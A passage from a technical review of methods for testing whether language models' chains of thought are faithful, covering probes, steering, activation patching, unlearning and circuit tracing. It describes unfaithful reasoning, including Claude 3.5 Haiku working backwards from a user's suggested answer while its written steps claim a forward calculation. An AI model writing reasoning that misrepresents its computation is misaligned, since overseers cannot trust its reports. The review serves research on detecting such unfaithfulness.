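An earlier version of the three-way probe scored 99.9%. The researchers had labelled the continuations with a rule that looked for words such as "wait" and "actually". Some of the false statements they had inserted contained such words, so the label partly depended on the type of edit, and the probe learned to recognise the edit. After a language model relabelled the unclear cases, the same kind of probe on the same hidden states scored 75.0%, so the drop came entirely from the labels.

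The new labels were imperfect too. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, the bypass probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always answering "bypass". The probe was 21 points more accurate than this baseline on MMLU, equally accurate on GSM8K and 6 points less accurate on BBH. Jia and Mu attribute the poor BBH result to a training sample with too many GSM8K problems. A probe trained on such a sample could also score well by detecting GSM8K problems, since nearly all of their continuations were bypasses.

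Even a correct bypass label applies both when a model worked from the question and when it silently corrected the written step, so better labelling can't remove the main ambiguity. A probe trained on that label learns to give both cases the same score, even if the two are perfectly separable in the hidden states. To train a probe that separates them, researchers need examples whose mechanism they already know.

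### Steering

If a probe finds a direction in the hidden states that goes with some behaviour, researchers can test whether changing the states along that direction changes the behaviour. This is called steering. They add a direction d, multiplied by a strength α, while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Jia and Mu took the steering direction d from a probe for error propagation at layer 21, scaled it to length 1, and used steering strengths from −10 to 10. Across 11,556 generations, including controls, they found no reliable effect. In the main experiment, none of 726 attempts turned a bypass case into a wrong answer. Cases that had followed the error still ended in wrong answers 88% to 97% of the time across all strengths, compared with 94% without steering. Steering along a random direction gave about the same results.

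The total of 11,556 generations makes the null result look broader than it is. More than half of them tested other layers or compared datasets, and used samples made up mostly of bypass cases, so they provide little evidence about whether steering could stop the model from following an error. The evidence on that question comes mainly from one layer.

Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed 14 of 57 error-following cases (24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 37%). This was the best of 66 combinations of directions and strengths, so the true effect may be smaller. No combination changed more than 8.3% of bypass cases.

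Zhao and colleagues had more success. They compared two groups of reasoning steps: those with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9, meaning that altering the step strongly affected the answer, and those that scored 0. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction, added it only to the tokens of one altered step, and then made the model answer immediately.

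In the engagement test, the model had answered correctly despite the altered step, and the researchers counted how often steering made the answer wrong. In the disengagement test, the altered step had caused a wrong answer, and they counted how often steering in the opposite direction restored the right one. The table shows the results on MATH, although the steering direction came from another set of competition problems.

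| Model | Engagement: steered (%) | Engagement: random direction (%) | Disengagement: steered (%) | Disengagement: random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0 | 5.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 44.6 |

Each figure is for the best-performing layer, which favours every method somewhat. The engagement results for Qwen and Nemotron are still convincing, because random directions of the same length had far less effect. The disengagement results are weaker, because a random disturbance of the altered step was often enough to restore the right answer. Steering raised the model's attention to the step by 193% on average, but directly multiplying that attention by 100 changed far fewer answers than steering did in the engagement test for Qwen and Nemotron, so attention alone probably doesn't explain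 the effect.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the engagement test as forcing the model to reason with a step it had ignored. The result would look the same if the model had been reading the step and repairing it, and steering had disabled the repair. Adder B would start following the error if made to read the chain, and so would adder C if its checks were switched off. The count also includes every wrong answer, whether or not it follows from the altered number.

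The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- Jia and Mu's direction came from labels for what the model wrote, while Zhao and colleagues' came from measured effects on the answer.
- Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, which gave it time to recover from a push in either direction. An immediate answer leaves no such opportunity.
- A direction of length 1 multiplied by 10 may be small compared with Gemma's hidden states. Zhao and colleagues added the full difference between two averages.
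- The models were different, and all three of Zhao and colleagues' models in the table had training in long reasoning.

The choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cox and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B, the same model Jia and Mu used, and often reversed its answers. In one example, a steered model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they steered towards a particular answer, and they steered the answer's own tokens as well as the reasoning, so part of the effect may have come from steering the final word directly. Testing Zhao and colleagues' direction in Jia and Mu's set-up, with the model free to continue, would show more directly which differences matter.

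### What a failed steering attempt shows

A probe can read a signal perfectly and still give the wrong direction for steering. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the model has registered an error and −1 if it hasn't, and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves s, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose the later layers use the sum of the two numbers, s + 2n, which includes the error signal. Adding (1, −1) leaves this sum unchanged, so steering along the probe's direction does nothing. The difference between the average hidden states with and without a registered error is (2, 0), and adding that would change the sum.

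*ChainSearch* (2026), a study of a synthetic reasoning task, makes the same general point and therefore compares probe directions with ones optimised directly for steering. However, this may not be what went wrong for Jia and Mu, because one of their sets of directions included a difference between averages and had less effect than the set taken from a probe.

Steering can also fail because other parts of the model hold a copy of the information, or because the push is too weak. A push that is too strong can break the model. Yuan and colleagues blended hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts, and with an equal blend the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0%. They count this among the evidence that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But an intervention that destroys the model's ability to answer can't show whether the model normally uses the signal. In the same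 experiment, subtracting the error direction raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This gain may be chance, since there were few suitable problems, but it doesn't support the claim that the signal has no effect.

A failed steering attempt rules out only an effect of that direction on the measured outcome at the place and strength tested. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the answer, but the model may not use that direction in an ordinary run.

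### Comparing internal circuits with the written reasoning

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a detector that tries to compare the whole chain of thought with the computation behind it. It uses circuit tracing, which approximates a model with simpler, more readable features and estimates how much each feature contributes to the next.

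Tracing every token of a long chain takes a lot of compute, so the detector first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It favours tokens where the model's choice was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed. It traces a circuit for each sentence from these tokens, and a neural network turns the circuit into a list of numbers. To represent the written sentence, the detector averages the model's hidden states over the sentence at layer 15.

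This gives two graphs with one node per sentence. Links connect each sentence to the next and to later sentences with similar representations. The score is the distance between the graphs:

distance = min over π of Σ [ γ (A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − γ) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖² ] π(i, k) π(j, l)

X holds the sentence representations, and A holds the strengths of the links. The matching π pairs sentences i and j in one graph with k and l in the other, and γ sets the weight of the links. Chains whose distance exceeds a threshold count as unfaithful.

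Shen and colleagues compared the detector with 11 other methods on chains that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. The table gives accuracy, then F1, which combines the share of unfaithful chains that a method flags with the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful. CRV is an earlier circuit-based method that traces every token.

| Test set | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language model as judge | Adding mistakes | Early answering | Random |
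|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0 / 60.8 | Out of memory | 52.9 / 59.4 | 57.5 / 47.9 | 35.2 / 48.6 | 42.0 / 35.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 / 71.5 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 51.1 / 60.7 | 40.0 / 52.6 | 43.3 / 42.7 |
| AQuA | 77.0 / 72.8 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 71.6 / 66.7 | 72.4 / 53.3 | 43.2 / 37.4 |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0 / 79.7 | Out of memory | 70.2 / 69.2 | 46.4 / 51.6 | 46.4 / 48.3 | 35.7 / 43.8 |

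CIE-Scorer did best on all four sets, but its lead in F1 over the next-best method was only 1.4 to 4.2 points. The test sets also seem small. On TruthfulQA, the accuracies of the methods that don't use circuits are all consistent with a test set of 90 chains, which would give a score of 78% a margin of error of about nine points.

Both of the detector's graphs come from the model's internal states, although its name suggests that it measures a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it computed. The detector learns from human labels how to represent and compare the graphs. Training reduces the distance between them for chains labelled faithful and increases it for the rest. The distance is therefore partly a learned prediction of the label, and the annotators assigned those labels from visible signs of unfaithfulness, so the detector has the same problem as Jia and Mu's probes. Some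 of what it learned carries over to other subjects, since a detector trained on the biology questions did as well on LogicQA as one trained on LogicQA. But in most transfers to or from AQuA, the algebra set, its F1 was less than half that of a detector trained on the target set.

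## Replacing, removing and tracing internal computation

A probe can find a number in a model's hidden states even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model does use it, researchers replace that part of the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes sentences about landmarks:

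1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Store the activation of one component, such as an attention head or a whole layer.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activation in place of its own.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Patching can distinguish adder C from adder D, which no choice of inputs could do. C reports the total in the chain after checking and repairing it, while D adds the numbers in the question. To patch them, we could run each adder on 111 + 435, store the total of 546 from one place inside it, and insert that total at the same place during a run on 204 + 443.

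| Where we insert 546 | C reports | D reports |
|---|---|---|
| Total read from the chain, before any check | 647 | 647 |
| Total read from the chain, after the check | 546 | 647 |
| Total added directly from the question | No such place | 546 |
| Number about to be reported | 546 | 546 |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the adders. In the first row, C repairs the inserted number just as it would repair altered text. In the last row, the number goes in too late to show where it would normally have come from. Nobody has labelled these places in a real model, so researchers patch many layers and positions and compare the results.

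### An edit that changes how the model uses a step

Kang and colleagues used patching to investigate why GPT-OSS-20B so often reaches the right total after an error in its working. They wrote 256 chains of thought in one fixed format, differing only in the numbers, and began with ordinary text edits. In the chain for 111 + 435, for example, the model has written "111 + 400 = 511" and is about to add 30. If the next line is changed to start from 611 instead of 511, the model should write 641 if it relies on that number and 541 if it doesn't.

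Across five steps of the chain, the model wrote the number implied by the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the step that requires only copying the finished total into the sentence "So the sum is", it copied the altered total only about half the time. In the other half, the model could have redone the last addition, which was still in the chain, so the result doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' inference that it had already determined its answer independently of the chain.

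Editing several numbers at once was more informative. The total 511 appears twice, at the end of one addition and at the start of the next.

| Edited text | Next number follows the edit (%) |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4 |
| Second 511 | 21.1 |
| Second 511 and the addition just before it | 52.7 |
| Both copies of 511 | 100.0 |

When both copies were wrong, the model always followed them, even though the page then contained a false sum and the question still implied 541. So at this step the written total determines what comes next, as long as its two copies agree. Most of the null results from editing one copy are therefore cases of surface robustness, at least for the next number.

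Something else must help the model when the copies differ. If it relied on only one copy, the first two percentages should add up to about 100. They total 30.5, so the model usually uses the correct copy. Kang and colleagues think it computes the correct subtotal from the numbers in the question. The written addition probably helps too, since altering it as well raised the rate from 21.1% to 52.7%.

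Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an error and had a language model label the 3,072 continuations. In 66.6%, the model openly corrected the error. In 15.7%, it added a step that cancelled the error, and in 6.0% it reached a wrong total and then stated the right one. They regard the last two groups as justifications of an answer the model already had. This reading is plausible for one chain that arrived at 601 and continued "So the sum is 901?", because 901 appeared nowhere in the working. It is less convincing for "252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325", because the model could find the 325 by comparing the erroneous 500 with the 175 in the question, without knowing the final total.

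#### Patching by layer

A text edit enters the model before its first layer. To test the effect of introducing the altered number later, Kang and colleagues took its hidden state from a run where that number was correct and inserted it at one layer at a time. They did this for the step in the example, where text edits had succeeded 21.1% of the time.

Patches in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the number implied by the edit, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original number unchanged. Late patches have little effect because the model has already passed the number on to later positions. A number inserted at the start goes through the early layers, where the model could compare it with the rest of the chain, but a number inserted at layer 5 or later skips them. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model checks the chain in its early layers and relies less on a number that fails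 the check.

A follow-up experiment replaced the hidden state at every layer up to a chosen one, and the pattern was very similar. The later layers of the altered number's own hidden state again mattered, which suggests that the model marks that state as doubtful. But a hidden state from a middle layer may contain more than the number itself. By layer 5, it could also contain information about the sum in the run it came from, which might make the patch more effective than a text edit for a different reason.

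#### Forcing the model's attention

Attention patterns are the weights that set how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. If the model responds to an edit by drawing on other parts of the text, preventing that response should make the edit more effective. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems, with and without an edit, and imposed them on the 256 edited chains. The results are for the same step as before.

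| Attention during the edited run | Next number follows the edit (%) |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1 |
| Forced to match unedited runs | 73.3 |
| Forced to match other edited runs | 14.7 |

When the model was forced to keep the attention patterns from its unedited runs, the altered number usually determined what it wrote next. This suggests that the model normally uses the step but stops relying on it after an edit, so a text edit underestimates how much the step matters in an ordinary run. We would expect the same of adder C if it could not check the chain. D wouldn't follow the edit, because it normally attends to the question.

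The third row rules out the simplest objection, that forcing any pattern on the model makes it follow edits. But the control is imperfect because patterns from unedited runs, unlike those from edited runs, don't suit an edited chain, and this mismatch never occurs in normal use. Forced attention might therefore create a route from the altered number to the answer that the model doesn't ordinarily use, or strengthen a minor one. The written number and the model's own calculation might also each have been sufficient to produce the answer in the unedited run, and the forced pattern might have favoured the written number when the two disagreed.

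Results from other steps strengthen this concern. At the first addition, forcing attention patterns from edited runs often made the model write apparently random numbers. At the step that copies the total, the model followed the edit less often under either kind of forced pattern than when its attention was free. Kang and colleagues suspect that forcing attention generally damages the model's mechanisms, and that the original answer survives at the copying step because more mechanisms support it. It would help to force the same patterns on unedited chains and measure how often the model still gets the right number.

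Kang and colleagues found some support for a doubt signal with another method. Subtracting a direction that earlier researchers had linked to backtracking raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions had no meaningful effect. But the hidden states of edited numbers didn't differ from those of ordinary numbers along that direction, so they consider the result inconclusive.

The evidence that the edit changed the mechanism is still fairly good, because the layer patches and the forced attention support the same conclusion and have different weaknesses. Most of it comes from one step in one kind of sum, although the layer pattern recurred at another step when the researchers left out their instruction to add step by step.

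### Patches that open an unused route

As with steering, a successful patch may rely on something the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that just outputs its input. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, then combines them:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third carries the input to the output.

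Suppose the input is 3, so the hidden state is (3, 0, 3), and we patch in activations from a run with input 5. Replacing the third number gives (3, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. If we instead patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two numbers, the hidden state becomes (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 · 1 + 3 = 5. This patch looks equally successful, but it uses the difference in the first number to activate the second and leaves the third unchanged.

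Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They used an algorithm to find a direction in one layer that would change the model's choice when patched. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They did the same with a direction in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, and the reduction only fell from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reverses. They had other evidence that the model used this second direction.

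Comparing a small patch with a patch of the whole component is a useful but inconclusive check. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, which scored 123.6%. The size of the change to the hidden state isn't a reliable check either, because a patch can activate a dormant route without moving that state further than ordinary inputs do. The same paper mentions a reply by Wu and others that such effects can still be meaningful. That is reasonable if the aim is to control a model, but it doesn't help identify which route produced an answer.

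Kang and colleagues replaced a token's whole hidden state in the residual stream, so this problem is less likely to affect their layer results. They also forced attention patterns, a different kind of intervention that could still activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

#### Two descriptions of the same network

In the toy network, even the distinction between the real route and the dormant one depends on how we describe the hidden state. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. Instead of the three original numbers, we can measure the hidden state along three other directions, which are also at right angles to one another:

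| Direction | Varies with the input? | Affects the output? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| (1, −1, 2) | Yes | No |
| (−1, 1, 1) | No | Yes |

In this description, (1, 1, 0) carries the input to the output. The third number, which looked like the real route before, is now an equal mixture of a direction that can't affect the output and a dormant one. Both descriptions predict the result of every patch, so no experiment on the hidden layer can distinguish them. The XOR networks had a similar problem because several different subcircuits reproduced the network's outputs.

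Makelov and colleagues reply that real models offer more grounds for choosing between descriptions. Redescribing GPT-2 in this way would mean mixing the activations of separate components, such as one layer's neurons and the residual stream. The model's architecture is therefore a reason to prefer one description, though this is weaker evidence than a test that rules out the other. The problem is also less serious for C and D, because they take the total from different places in the text, and redescribing one layer doesn't change where information entered it.

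### Components that take over after a removal

Researchers can also remove an activation, usually by replacing it with zeros or with activations from unrelated prompts. The answer can stay the same even if the removed component had contributed to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often partly compensated by contributing more than before.

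They illustrate this with a small causal model. A component x normally supplies the answer u, and a backup f watches it:

output = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Let u be 647. In the intact run, x supplies 647 and f supplies nothing. If we remove x, f supplies 647 instead, so the output doesn't change, even though x had produced all of it.

We can still detect x's contribution by removing it while holding f at 0. This measures the direct effect, whereas ordinary removal measures the total effect, including how later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues compared the two on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's score, so removing a layer that directly contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

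Part of the compensation came from other attention layers, and part came from late layers that usually reduce the score of the most likely answer. These late layers reduced the score less when it was already lower. The model had backup components even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had earlier been proposed as the explanation for such components.

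A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was unused. Testing the direct effect helps for components at the position where the model writes its answer. It doesn't work for the hidden states of the chain of thought, which have no direct effect in this sense because they can affect the answer only through attention at later positions. Testing these states requires holding particular later components fixed, one route at a time, which brings back the interactions that complicate mediation analysis.

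### Unlearning the content of a step

Tests that edit a chain leave the model's learned knowledge intact. If someone deletes "Eyeglasses bend light" from the working, the model may still know it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge from the model itself. Their test has four stages:

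1. The model answers a question directly, then writes a chain of thought and answers again. The researchers keep only questions where the two answers agree.
2. They split the chain into sentences and train a separate copy of the model to forget each one.
3. Each copy answers the question again without writing a chain.
4. If forgetting at least one sentence changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful.

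The training lowers the probability of the sentence's content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the test, gives the part of the training objective that does the forgetting:

forgetting loss = (2/β) · average of log( 1 + (p_new / p_old)^β )

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the text before and during training, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at about 13.9, when the two probabilities are equal, and falls to 11.7 when the new probability is a tenth of the old. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions after unrelated text.

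Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Forgetting changed at least one answer for between 22% and 71% of chains, depending on the model and the questions. It usually affected more chains than inserting a mistake did. For Llama-3-8B on the school science questions of OpenBookQA, for example, forgetting affected 44.3% of chains and inserting a mistake affected 18.0%. Sometimes inserting a mistake affected more, as with Phi-3 on StrategyQA (49.7%, compared with 22.2% for forgetting).

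Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons for an unchanged answer. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. These are much the same possibilities as after a text edit, so changing the model instead of the text does not remove the ambiguity. They therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on faithfulness.

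#### Side effects of forgetting

A lower bound is valid only if the answers that changed did so for the right reason. Tutek and colleagues checked that accuracy on general exam questions barely changed and that the altered models gave the same answers as before to between 95% and 99.5% of other questions from the same dataset. But a chain passes if forgetting any one of its sentences changes the answer, so it has as many chances to pass as it has sentences. If forgetting each sentence had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer by accident, a ten-sentence chain would pass by accident about a third of the time.

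Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They repeated the test with Llama-3-8B using each real step, an irrelevant sentence in its place, and the real step with its words shuffled. The table shows the percentage of chains that passed each version.

| Questions | Real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
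|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

In one case, the model correctly chose eyeglasses as an object that refracts light. Making it forget the step about eyeglasses changed its answer, but so did making it forget a sentence about how long things take to decompose.

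On average, then, most of the original effect could come from the training procedure. The rest is still evidence that content matters, since at least 14.2% of chains must have passed with the real step and failed with the irrelevant one. Mitsuhashi and colleagues caution that subtracting one rate from the other may not isolate the effect of content exactly. Some irrelevant sentences may disturb the model more than the real step would, and the model may be able to work out what a shuffled sentence meant.

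The gap between real and control steps was much smaller for a model with 70 billion parameters. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but they do not test this. If they are right, the test will produce more uninformative null results as models grow.

Tutek and colleagues offer two further results as support. The more thoroughly a model forgot a step, the more often its answer changed (a correlation of 0.935), but stronger training would also cause more side effects. They also had models write new chains after the forgetting, and a language model judged that between 67% and 94% of these supported a different answer from the original chain. But they had selected cases where the altered model gave the same changed answer with and without a chain, so most of the new chains could hardly have supported the original answer.

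The choice of questions limits what any result can show. Tutek and colleagues keep cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, because they say this is the only way to confidently claim that both answers used the same reasoning. But adders C and D also give the same answer, so agreement doesn't justify that confidence. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model uses the written text, as with the hinted questions that Zaman and Srivastava applied it to.

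### Removing concepts that two runs share

Researchers can remove concepts from the model's hidden states while it runs, instead of retraining it. They first have to identify those concepts, often with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein combined this tool with patching in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026). On school maths problems, they inserted features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. This made the answer significantly more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Even so, a direct answer may not normally depend on those features.

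Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested that dependence. They ran five models on each question with and without a chain of thought and recorded the hidden state r at the position of the answer. They then found the features active in both runs, subtracted those features from the direct run to get a new state r′, and measured how far the probability of the answer ŷ fell:

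Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat larger values as stronger evidence of faithfulness.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of features active in only one run. It also had a larger effect than removing unshared features that changed the hidden state by the same amount, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. But removing the most strongly active features of the direct run, shared or not, had a slightly larger effect. The shared features may therefore matter because they are the strongest in any run on that question, rather than because the chain uses them.

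The measurements also show that similarity between the two runs is a poor substitute for intervention. When the features were more similar than usual, Δp was above its median only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Δp also depended heavily on the layer. It usually peaked in the middle to late layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. A single figure for a model therefore depends on which layers the researcher includes. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the peak or the mean.

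A more basic problem with reading Δp as faithfulness is that a model can score high without using its written reasoning. Adder B adds the numbers in the question and ignores the chain, so its internal state is the same with and without one. All its active features would be shared between the two cases, and removing them would destroy the answer, giving a very high Δp. The measure tests whether direct answering and answering after a chain rely on common concepts, which is useful to know but does not distinguish C from D.

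A low Δp is also ambiguous, because later layers may restore what the researchers removed. The score also doesn't measure whether the features match the chain's wording. In a case study of a question about Chinese folk art, Wang and colleagues found that some features with a large effect were missing from the written reasoning, and that parts of that reasoning matched none of the strongest features.

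### Tracing a route through the model

All the methods so far need a guess about what to replace or remove. Researchers use circuit tracing to build attribution graphs, which are meant to provide that guess. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The replacement model, a simplified version of Claude, has 30 million features. After tracing a single prompt, the researchers discard the weak connections and group features with related meanings. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing or swapping groups of features in that model.

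To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model could go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route can determine the answer even though a shortcut operates alongside it. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined, so overdetermination is probably common.

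They then compared three chains of thought:

| Calculation in the chain | What the graph showed | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The model computed the square root of 64 | Faithful reasoning |
| Cosine of 23423, with no suggested answer | No sign of a real calculation, though the model claimed to use a calculator | A guess |
| Cosine of 23423, with a suggested final answer of 4 | The model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 | Reasoning backwards from the suggestion |

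In the third case, the model worked backwards from the user's answer of 4. It was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it chose 0.8 as the cosine to get 4. Its written working instead went from the cosine to the answer.

Two experiments support this account. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggested answer changed the working to end at the new suggestion, whereas the model computed the square root correctly whatever the user suggested. The second experiment uses only inputs and outputs, so it would have revealed the suggestion's influence without the graph, which adds an account of how that influence worked.

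The claim that the model was guessing is weaker, because it rests on finding no calculation in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out a calculation their method doesn't capture. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the differences between the two appear in the graph as uninterpretable errors.

The suppression experiments also have limits. The researchers set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of just switching them off, which could have effects of its own. Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because they held activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

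The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. They also had a clear idea of what they would find in the three chains, which an auditor looking for unknown problems would not have. The three chains show that internal evidence can sometimes distinguish real reasoning from reasoning worked backwards from an answer, but they don't establish how often either occurs.

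The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given and doesn't trace what caused them, so it couldn't explain why Claude attended to the user's suggestion. This limitation matters particularly for edited chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, the response to an altered number seems to involve a shift in attention, so a graph of such a run could show the computation the model used after the edit, but not why it stopped using the earlier one.

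## Checking faithfulness tests against cases with known answers

Text edits, probes and circuit tracing can give conflicting results on the same chain of thought. To find out which method to trust, researchers need cases where they already know how the model reached its answer. A test that gives adders C and D the same score has failed, because we specified that C computes its answer from the chain of thought and D from the question.

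Real models don't come with a specification. Researchers have four main ways to get known cases, and the resulting labels establish different things.

| Source of the label | What the label establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a new fact | One explanation agrees with the new fact and another doesn't | Whether the model accepted the fact and used it |
| Planting a decisive cue | The cue makes an answer more likely | Whether the cue decided this run, and whether it acted through the chain |
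| Building a network with a known algorithm | What the network computes | Whether language models work in a similar way |
| Asking people to read the chain | Readers see signs of unfaithfulness in the text | Which mechanism produced the answer |

We can be most certain of a network's mechanism when the network is built by hand. Makelov and colleagues knew which patches used a dormant route because they had chosen every weight in their toy network. Training a network on a known task gives less certainty, since several subcircuits could account for the XOR networks' outputs. But the hand-built network doesn't write a chain of thought, so a test that works on it may still fail on a language model.

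### Giving a model a new fact

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made pairs of models that should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should say that she isn't a singer. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

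They score both explanations on the same copy and count how often a faithfulness metric F prefers the right one. They call this share causal diagnosticity:

D = (1/n) Σ 1[ F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation) ]

The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. The tasks were fact checking, analogies, questions that require several facts, and object counting. In one counting problem, the model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two.

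In the main experiments, they put the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations to match. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
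| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable test. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, though the difference was statistically reliable in only five. CC-SHAP had a slightly higher average but varied much more. The filler-token test usually ranked the right explanation higher for Qwen on fact checking and the wrong one higher for Gemma, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. Zaman and Srivastava also tried larger Qwen models and found no consistent improvement with size.

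For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP did best, with scores from 0.35 to 0.90. Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test scored 0 throughout, largely because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and a metric with only two possible scores often gives both explanations the same one. If ties earned half a point, a metric that always tied would score 0.5, the same as guessing. The tie rule also explains part of the large gain that Zaman and Srivastava found when they replaced yes-or-no scores with changes in probability. On fact checking with Qwen, the replacement raised the filler-token test's score from 0.008 to 0.82.

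The labels also depend on the edits working. The researchers therefore checked whether each edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the new facts contradicted well-known ones. The analogy labels are therefore the least reliable, and CC-SHAP's 0.94, the highest score in the table, comes from that task.

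Even a perfect score here wouldn't show that a metric can distinguish C from D, because the two copies differ in the facts they were given, not in whether they use the chain.

### Labels from people who read the chain

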